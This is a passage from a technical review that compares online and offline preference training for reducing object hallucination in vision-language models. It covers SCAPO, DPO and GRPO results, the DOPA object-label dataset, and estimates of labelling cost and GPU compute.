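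The update uses these rewards directly as token advantages, without a critic or comparisons between answers in a group. If all eight sampled descriptions correctly mention the cat, SCAPO reinforces every mention, whereas GRPO has no net effect on mentions of the cat because the group's advantages add up to zero. A later mistake doesn't lower the advantage of an earlier part, even if that part led to the mistake. Because training used each batch for only one update, PPO's ratio stayed essentially at 1 and clipping had no effect. In practice, SCAPO was REINFORCE with a reward for each part and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

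When Long and colleagues split the credit even more finely, rewarding individual objects instead of parts, training became unstable and hallucination rose along with coverage. They suggest that the finer split broke the connection between an object and the words around it.

Their tests of the reward's other features are inconclusive. The tests used MMHal-Bench, where the untrained model hallucinated in 38 of 96 answers and SCAPO in 32.

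| Version of SCAPO | MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 3.52 | 32 of 96 |
| True objects can offset false ones in the same part | 3.48 | 32 of 96 |
| No penalty for parts without objects | 3.46 | 33 of 96 |
| Full reward for repeated objects | 3.41 | 36 of 96 |

The differences between these versions are well within the benchmark's margin of error. Even the improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance.

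SCAPO left seven scores on general ability almost unchanged. On Qwen3-VL, a newer model, it raised the AMBER Caption Score from 76.0 to 78.8, a gain less than half as large as on Qwen2.5-VL. One possible reason is that the label vocabulary came from the older model's answers.

Other projects avoid punishing the whole answer in different ways. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* trained a model to find the hallucinated words and penalized only those tokens, which worked better than ordinary GRPO. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) keeps GRPO's single advantage per answer but adds separate reward terms for coverage, the middle of the caption, its end and its length. It targets a peak in hallucination in the middle of long captions.

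### How much the labels contributed

COCO's labels leave many objects unmarked, so a program can't use them to check whether an unlabelled object is in an image. Long and colleagues therefore built a dataset called DOPA (dense object presence and absence) from 5,000 COCO training images. They collected the objects the model mentioned in its answers and reduced them to 160 labels with 894 word forms. Qwen3.6-27B then judged whether each of the 160 objects was visible in each image, for a total of 800,000 judgements. During training, a program could score an answer just by looking up these judgements.

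People checked 30 random judgements per label. If they found an error, the researchers revised the instructions, repeated the labelling and checked 30 new judgements, until a sample contained no errors. This is a fairly weak test, since a label with a 2% error rate would pass it 55% of the time. Almost half of the labels apply to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images, so 30 random images would usually contain no example, and the check could easily miss a failure to recognise the object.

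A second SCAPO run used COCO's ordinary labels instead, so comparing the two runs shows the effect of the labels. The second run's Caption Scores are calculated from its published rates.

| | Untrained | SCAPO, COCO labels | SCAPO, DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, hallucinated share of mentions | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| AMBER, coverage | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.2% |
| AMBER, Caption Score | 76.5 | 78.1 | 82.8 |
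| COCO, hallucinated share of mentions | 15.1% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| COCO, coverage | 64.3% | 78.8% | 73.7% |
| Expanded COCO labels, hallucinated share of mentions | 11.8% | 11.6% | 9.4% |
| Expanded COCO labels, coverage | 50.5% | 52.0% | 69.6% |
| Expanded COCO labels, Caption Score | 64.2 | 65.5 | 78.7 |

With ordinary labels, SCAPO scored only 0.4 points higher than DPO on AMBER, and on the expanded COCO labels it scored 65.5 to DPO's 70.0. Most of SCAPO's lead over DPO outside COCO's own label set therefore depended on the DOPA labels. But those labels weren't sufficient by themselves, since GRPO also used them and did badly.

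Each run also improved coverage most on the labels it was trained with. Training on COCO's labels raised coverage by 14.5 points on those labels but by only about two points on AMBER. The model evidently learned in part which kinds of object earn a reward. AMBER is the fairest of the three tests because its images and labels are unrelated to the training data.

On AMBER, SCAPO hardly changed the hallucination rate. The model mentioned more objects, which works out to roughly 12% more false objects per image. Its descriptions were more informative, but SCAPO reduced hallucination only on the COCO images.

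### Was it a fair test of online against offline training?

The online and offline methods were tested on the same base model, and Qwen3.6-27B supplied the judgements for both, but they learned from different kinds of label. Long and colleagues could also have used the online methods' object labels to rank pairs for DPO, which would have made the comparison much cleaner, but they did not try this. They list detailed settings for the online runs but not for the offline ones, so it's unclear how carefully they tuned DPO.

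The results compare DPO on fixed answers from the starting model with GRPO on new answers from the model as it changed during training. Plain DPO did better at describing images than plain GRPO. The results can't show that off-policy data is worse than on-policy data, because the offline pairs came from the model's own answers.

DPO lowered the model's score on AMBER's yes/no questions from 83.9% to 71.8%, and on PhD, another set of questions about hallucination, from 66.6 to 61.0. The three other offline methods lost at most a point on AMBER. Two of them, mDPO and OPA-DPO, use an anchor term to keep the preferred answer probable, so uncontrolled drift is a plausible cause of DPO's drop. DPO doesn't always cause such a large drop. *DA-DPO* reports that plain DPO scored 87.3 on AMBER's yes/no questions with the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL, after training on 50,000 pairs.

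Most of SCAPO's gain in yes/no accuracy came from how the model was prompted. The model first described the image, then answered with that description in the prompt. This procedure alone raised accuracy from 83.9% to 86.9% before SCAPO training, and the training added only another half a percentage point.

### Other GRPO and DPO runs on the same base model

GRPO outperformed plain DPO in another experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In *Staying VIGILant*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model with DPO on 120,000 preference pairs and another with GRPO, which used accuracy on POPE questions as the reward.

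| Training | POPE, adversarial questions | MathVista (visual mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 80.5 | 48.2 |
| DPO | 82.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 50.1 |
| VIGIL | 86.9 | 49.5 |

The paper concludes that GRPO is less suited to reducing hallucination, but it compares GRPO with its own proposed method, VIGIL. GRPO scored 1.3 points higher than plain DPO on POPE, but this isn't strong evidence for online training because only GRPO was rewarded for the skill POPE tests. The benchmark also requires one-word answers, so it can't measure whether a model hallucinates less by saying less.

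VIGIL is an offline method that adds an image term to DPO, much like OPA-DPO's. It masks the model's access to the image instead of damaging the image. Xiao, Liu and colleagues found that masking worked better than replacing the image with a black one, which scored 84.7. The black image may have done worse because it is unlike anything the model normally receives. They built on DPO because GRPO would need extra rollouts without the image.

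Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, started from plain GRPO and made it reward honest uncertainty. They trained InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Part of the reward is

−(confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.81, but one with a confidence of 0.2 loses only 0.04. The model can also answer "I am not sure". This earns a reward only if most of the eight sampled answers to the prompt are wrong, and it costs reward if the question was answerable, so the model can't profit from refusing everything.

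Both models reportedly hallucinated less with SAVOR than with plain GRPO or several DPO-type methods. On POPE's adversarial questions, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.272 with plain GRPO and 0.085 with SAVOR. Part of the improvement in accuracy may come from a step after training that the other trained models could not use. If the model's confidence is below 0.5, the program crops and enlarges the most relevant part of the image and asks the model again.

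*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small experiment that used DPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own answers, with randomly ranked pairs as an unusual control. The share of mentions that were hallucinated fell from 8.3% to 7.3% with pairs verified by a checking program, to 7.9% with pairs ranked by a reward model, and to 8.2% with randomly ranked pairs. Because the random pairs had almost no effect, most of the small improvement seems to have come from the labels or from the larger number of verified pairs, although the paper concludes that the labels added little.

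### Reinforcement learning for reasoning can weaken grounding

Most GRPO training of vision-language models aims to improve reasoning on mathematics and science questions, not to reduce hallucination. The reward depends on the final answer and its format, so if a model misdescribes a diagram but still reaches the correct answer, training reinforces the false description.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight such reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they started from. All eight did worse on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. Models trained only with reinforcement learning did better than those that had supervised fine-tuning first. On 500 perception questions, for example, four 7B models trained only with reinforcement learning scored between 60% and 63%, while two that had supervised fine-tuning first scored 56% and 59%.

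The reasoning models paid less attention to the image, especially in long answers. When the researchers artificially lengthened the reasoning, accuracy on hallucination tests rose and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths than accuracy in mathematics did. Too much reasoning therefore seems to cause part of the problem. However, the released models had different training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

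Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment to test whether GRPO needs the images at all. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, they trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 2,100 geometry problems. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image or a diagram from another problem. They then tested the models with the correct images.

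| Average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| GRPO with the correct images | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| GRPO with blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| GRPO with images from other problems | 42.5% | 54.2% |

For the 7B model, training with the wrong images worked at least as well as training with the right ones, so a higher score on visual reasoning doesn't prove that a model sees better. The model still relied on images about as much after ordinary GRPO as before. When the test images were blank, its accuracy fell by 21.7 points before training and by 22.8 points after.

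*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion, from its own tests with hidden images, that rewarding final answers teaches models to bypass the picture. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), separate tests of vision showed no steady improvement from the base model to the RL-trained model, even though benchmark scores rose.

Other results suggest the opposite. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models acting as agents attend more to the image. Increasing that attention by hand, without any training, reproduced part of the improvement. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) found that both DPO and GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning on tasks that depend on vision, GRPO by 3.4 points, but it did not compare them with the untrained model.

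In *SCOPD*, Jeddi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.25 on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, both before and after GRPO. It scored 64.35 after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO barely changed most other scores either, so the run may have been too weak to reveal an effect.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) may reconcile these findings. Long training on real images that also updated the image encoder could weaken a model's ability to locate and read things in a picture while its benchmark scores kept rising. But when the researchers built tasks that the model could solve only by finding the right object, the same learning rule improved its ability to locate objects, including on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

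## Hallucination reduction per label and per GPU-hour

Online training uses extra computation to sample new answers, which is worthwhile if it removes more hallucination or needs fewer expensive labels. Published results allow rough estimates of hallucination reduction per label and per GPU-hour (one graphics card running for one hour), but only a few of these results are directly comparable.

### What counts as one label

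The experiments use four kinds of label, which differ greatly in how much information they contain. The examples below use the invented kitchen and its long description, which wrongly mentions a bowl and a refrigerator.

| Kind of label | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | which of two answers is better | the short description beats the long one |
| Human correction | every error in an answer, with a replacement | delete the bowl and change the refrigerator to an oven |
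| AI judgement | a model's verdict on an answer, a pair or a single claim | "Is there a bowl on the table?" No |
| Object annotation | whether one object is in the image | bowl: absent |

The sample sizes reported in papers often differ from the number of labels. RLAIF-V's 16,000 prompts required far more than 16,000 judgements, because a model checked every claim in several answers per prompt. Ten answers of eight claims each would require 1.28 million judgements. Each of OPA-DPO's 4,800 samples also combines several labels. Yang and colleagues list LLaVA-RLHF with 122,000 samples, which matches the number of supervised examples that Sun and colleagues converted from older datasets. Sun and colleagues' preference data contained 10,000 labelled comparisons.

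Object annotations produce the largest label counts. SCAPO, for example, has 800,000, one for each of 160 objects in each of 5,000 images. The average image contains 10.75 of the 160 objects, so about 54,000 annotations mark an object as present and the rest mark one as absent.

### How much hallucination the labels removed

Yang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, a table of AMBER results on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They retested every model in the table except mDPO, whose numbers come from its own paper.

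| Training | Labels | Answers with a hallucination | Relative change | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 34.7% | | 51.6% |
| HA-DPO | 6,000 samples, GPT-4 | 35.6% | +3% | 52.1% |
| POVID | 17,000 samples, GPT-4V | 34.3% | −1% | 51.3% |
| mDPO | 10,000 samples, GPT-4V | 24.5% | −29% | 52.4% |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 prompts, 34B judge | 16.2% | −53% | 50.4% |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 samples, GPT-4V | 11.6% | −67% | 47.9% |

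These rows can be compared, although the methods also differ in prompts, losses and number of passes. The number of samples is a poor predictor of the result. POVID used more than three times as many samples as OPA-DPO and barely changed the hallucination rate. mDPO removed less hallucination than OPA-DPO but raised coverage slightly. Its Caption Score, calculated from these averages, is 67.7%, higher than both the untrained model's and OPA-DPO's.

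All of these methods are offline. Each row of the next table compares another system's model just before and just after its preference training or reinforcement learning. These systems used different models and measures, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| System | Training | Labels | Measure | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | PPO | 10,000 human comparisons | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 67% | 68% | +1% |
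| RLHF-V | DPO | 1,400 human corrections | answers with any hallucination (human judges) | 65.1% | 55.5% | −15% |
| Fine-grained DPO | DPO | 16,000 descriptions marked by people | inaccurate share of descriptive words | 29% | 17% | −41% |
| MM-RLHF, 7B | DPO | 120,000 human-ranked pairs | captions with a hallucinated object | 44.0% | 41.7% | −5% |
| InstructBLIP with an object reward | PPO | existing COCO labels | captions with a hallucinated object | 59.1% | 17.8% | −70% |
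| SCAPO | online, no critic | 800,000 AI object annotations | AMBER, hallucinated share of mentions | 4.9% | 4.8% | −2% |

The smallest and largest changes both come from online training, so the choice between online and offline explains little of the variation here. SCAPO's row also understates the benefit of its labels, which was mostly higher coverage.

Dividing these reductions by the number of labels would be misleading, because the first labels usually help most. With OPA-DPO on the 7B model, the first 2,400 samples lowered the AMBER rate by 19.6 percentage points (8.2 per thousand samples), and the next 2,400 lowered it by 3.5 (1.5 per thousand). A small dataset will therefore look efficient by this measure even if its labels are ordinary. More labels also don't always help. When Yang and colleagues trained the 13B model with DPO alone, doubling the data from 2,400 to 4,800 samples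 raised the rate from 25.6% to 27.5%.

The best controlled comparison of label types is still Yu and colleagues' test, in which about 200 corrections worked as well as 2,200 comparisons. Each correction changed 2.65 segments on average, so the 200 corrections contained about 530 separate fixes. Counting each fix as a label reduces the advantage from elevenfold to about fourfold.

### What labels cost

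Sun and colleagues' 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, or $5,000 including trials, which is 30 to 50 cents each. At those prices, 2,200 comparisons cost $660 to $1,100, so 200 corrections with the same effect would be cheaper if each cost less than $3.30 to $5.50. This estimate favors corrections, because only the corrections applied to the trained model's own answers.

A detailed correction that took eight minutes, roughly MM-RLHF's pace for long answers, would cost $2 if annotators earned $15 an hour, which is still below the break-even price.

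*Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives another estimate of labelling time, from a different task. Its 112 annotators looked for defects in 30,096 computer-generated images, drawing a box around each defect and describing it briefly. This took about 1,085 hours in total, or just over two minutes per image. Such precise labels can also be noisy. When other annotators relabelled the test images, their boxes matched the originals with an F1 score of only 0.28 for visual flaws and 0.41 for mismatches with the prompt.

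AI judgements replace most of this work with computation. At five seconds each, Long and colleagues' 800,000 judgements would take people more than 1,100 hours. People spot-checked only 4,800 judgements per full round.

### Counting the computation

The number of parameters and tokens gives a rough estimate of training compute. For each token, the forward pass, in which a model reads text and predicts each next token, takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters, takes about four.

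Suppose a 7B model trains once on 10,000 prompts. Each image becomes 576 tokens and each answer has 300. Ignoring the image encoder and the few tokens in the question, one forward pass over one answer takes

2 × 7 billion × (576 + 300) ≈ 12.3 trillion operations

The table gives the compute per prompt, using one forward pass as the unit. An update takes three units because it requires a forward and a backward pass. The reward model and critic also have 7 billion parameters. GRPO gets its rewards from a table of object labels.

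| Step | DPO | PPO | GRPO, eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate answers | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Score them with the reference model | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Score them with the reward model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predict rewards with the critic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Update the policy | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| Update the critic | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| GPU-hours for 10,000 prompts | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

The last row assumes a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. Replacing the lookup table with a 7B reward model would raise GRPO's total to 48.

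DPO and PPO need similar amounts of computation because DPO trains on two answers per prompt and PPO on one. If the model being trained also generated DPO's two answers, that would add 2 units and make the totals equal, before counting any work to label the pair. PPO's total rises with the size of its helper models, reaching about 14 units with a 13B reward model and critic, as in LLaVA-RLHF.

The amount of arithmetic depends as much on the number of passes as on the algorithm. OPA-DPO's loss uses three answers with the intact image and two with a masked one, so each pass takes 20 units per prompt and four passes take 80. The fine-tuning beforehand makes two passes over two answers, which adds 12. The total of 92 units per prompt is more than twice what the single GRPO pass in the table requires, so an offline method doesn't necessarily need less arithmetic. However, Long and colleagues made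 eight passes over their 5,000 images, which comes to 320 units per image.

### Why generating answers takes longer than the arithmetic suggests

During an update, the GPU can process all the tokens of an answer at once because it already has the text. During generation, each token depends on the previous one, so the model needs 300 steps to write 300 tokens. At every step, the GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory, which is 14 gigabytes for a 7B model at two bytes per parameter.

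An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so each step takes at least 4.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.035 milliseconds. A GPU that writes one answer at a time therefore spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory, and would take about 3.5 hours to write 10,000 answers.

Writing many answers in parallel is much faster, because the GPU reads the parameters once per step for the whole batch. But it also has to read stored results for all the earlier tokens of every answer. In a model built like LLaVA-1.5-7B, these take about half a megabyte per token, and most of the tokens come from the image. For 64 parallel answers, the stored results average 24 gigabytes, more than the model itself. Each step then takes at least 11.5 milliseconds, and writing the 10,000 answers takes about nine minutes instead of the two expected from the arithmetic. Newer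 models such as Qwen2.5-VL store less per token, and eight GRPO answers to the same prompt can share the stored results for the image.

Answers also differ in length, so part of the hardware may sit idle until the longest is finished. Delays are worse when the model has to use tools. In *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), a study of agents that perform long tasks, eight H100s generated the next batch of answers while updating the model on the previous batch. Generation still took 264 of the 266 seconds in a GRPO step and 277 of the 289 seconds in a PPO step. Captions of 300 tokens should cause a much smaller delay.

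### When stored reference scores help

DPO compares the policy with a fixed reference model on a fixed set of answers, so a program can calculate the reference model's scores once and store them. This saves no arithmetic in a single pass, but it frees the 14 gigabytes of memory that a separate reference model would occupy. Over several passes, it also saves time. With seven passes, as in RLHF-V, the compute per prompt falls by 21%, from 56 units to 44.

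Online methods can't compute reference scores in advance, because the reference model has to score every new answer. Doing so also helps less with some offline losses. For example, OPA-DPO masks a new random part of the image for each batch, so the reference scores for masked images can't be reused unless the masks stay fixed.

*SWE-OPD* (2026) measured how much compute is saved by storing answers and their scores together. It trained coding models to match a stronger "teacher" model, a task unrelated to hallucination. For a 9B model, the online version took 1,024 GPU-hours. An offline version that generated the answers once and stored the teacher's scores took 416: 176 for generation, 48 for scoring and 192 for training. The offline version could also run these stages one after another on the same machines, which halved the GPUs needed from 64 to 32.

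### Measured training times

Only the first row of this table concerns hallucination. All figures are GPU-hours.

| Work | Task | Offline training | Online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | hallucination in image descriptions | under 8 (A100) | none |
| *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* | text answers | 65 (A100) | 730 with PPO (A100) |
| Hossain and Karmaker | comparing two texts | 33 with DPO (H100) | 160 to 320 with GRPO (H100) |
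| *OGPO* | robot control | 272 for four sets of tasks (RTX 4090) | 1,400 with GRPO for one set (A100) |

The second row is from *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Its elevenfold difference reflects PPO software that often left machines idle while they waited for each other, which the paper acknowledges. The difference in *OGPO* (2026) is even larger, even though its offline run used weaker graphics cards. However, its online training had to run a robot model in a simulator, which vision-language training doesn't require.

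*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) provides the closest check on the worked example, because its GRPO runs also sampled eight answers per prompt. Hossain and Karmaker trained small language models to find statements that two texts share or dispute. Three passes took about 11 hours with supervised training and 32.6 hours with DPO, each on one H100, and about 80 hours with GRPO on two to four H100s. DPO thus took about three times as long as supervised training, compared with the 2.7 times expected from the operation count. GRPO used five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO, compared with the expected five.

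GRPO also outperformed DPO in that study. An 8B model's F1 score for finding shared statements rose from 40.7 before training to 46.3 with DPO and 55.6 with GRPO. DPO gained more per GPU-hour on this task, but it lowered the score for disputed statements from 22.7 to 18.6, while GRPO raised it to 39.5. Supervised training used the least compute and beat both, scoring 60.0 on shared statements and 50.8 on disputed ones. The offline pairs may have contributed to DPO's weaker results, because their rejected answers came from a 1B model or a program that inserted errors.

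Combining offline and online training can limit the GPU time that online training needs. *InternVL3.5* (2025), a report on a family of open vision-language models, describes an offline stage followed by an online one, both aimed at reasoning rather than hallucination. The offline stage uses mixed preference optimization, which adds other loss terms to DPO's. The online stage uses GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. According to the report, offline methods train more efficiently but have a lower performance limit, and the combination beats either stage alone at a fraction of the GPU time. The online stage also omits the reference model, which in the worked example would reduce GRPO's compute from 40 units to 32.

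An offline stage could correct common hallucinations with little compute, leaving online training to handle those that remain or newly appear. *InternVL3.5* doesn't test this.

### When the extra computation can pay

Human labels are expensive compared with computation. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, the $3,000 to $5,000 that Sun and colleagues spent on comparisons would pay for 1,500 to 2,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, RLHF-V's training run would cost less than $16. An online method that saved a few thousand human comparisons could therefore use hundreds of extra GPU-hours without costing more overall.

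Online training saves labels only if it can score new answers without new labels, which a reward model makes possible. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model scored more than 25 answers for every comparison it was trained on, but the hallucination rate did not fall, so the extra scores were of little value.

Online DPO needs a new judgement for every pair. In the worked example, a 34B judge that reads the image and two answers would add about 6.5 units per prompt, compared with 8 units for the DPO update.

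Object labels are easier to reuse, because the objects in an image stay the same however the policy's answers change. The untrained model in Long and colleagues' experiment mentioned about five objects from the label list per answer, so scoring the 320,000 answers in a full run requires about 1.6 million lookups. If each of the original judgements took the 27B judge 700 tokens, building the label table would take about 21 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. Asking the judge about every mention during training would take about 43 GPU-hours per run. Four online methods in the main comparison used the same table, so the net saving would be about 150 GPU-hours.

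SCAPO could use even fewer labels, because it only checks objects that an answer mentions. A program could query the judge the first time an answer about an image mentions an object, then store the result. A reward that includes coverage needs the complete list, because it also counts objects that the answer leaves out.

The PPO run on InstructBLIP needed no new annotation because it used COCO's existing object labels. But object labels can't be used to check for errors about anything other than objects, which accounted for 59% of RLHF-V's corrections.
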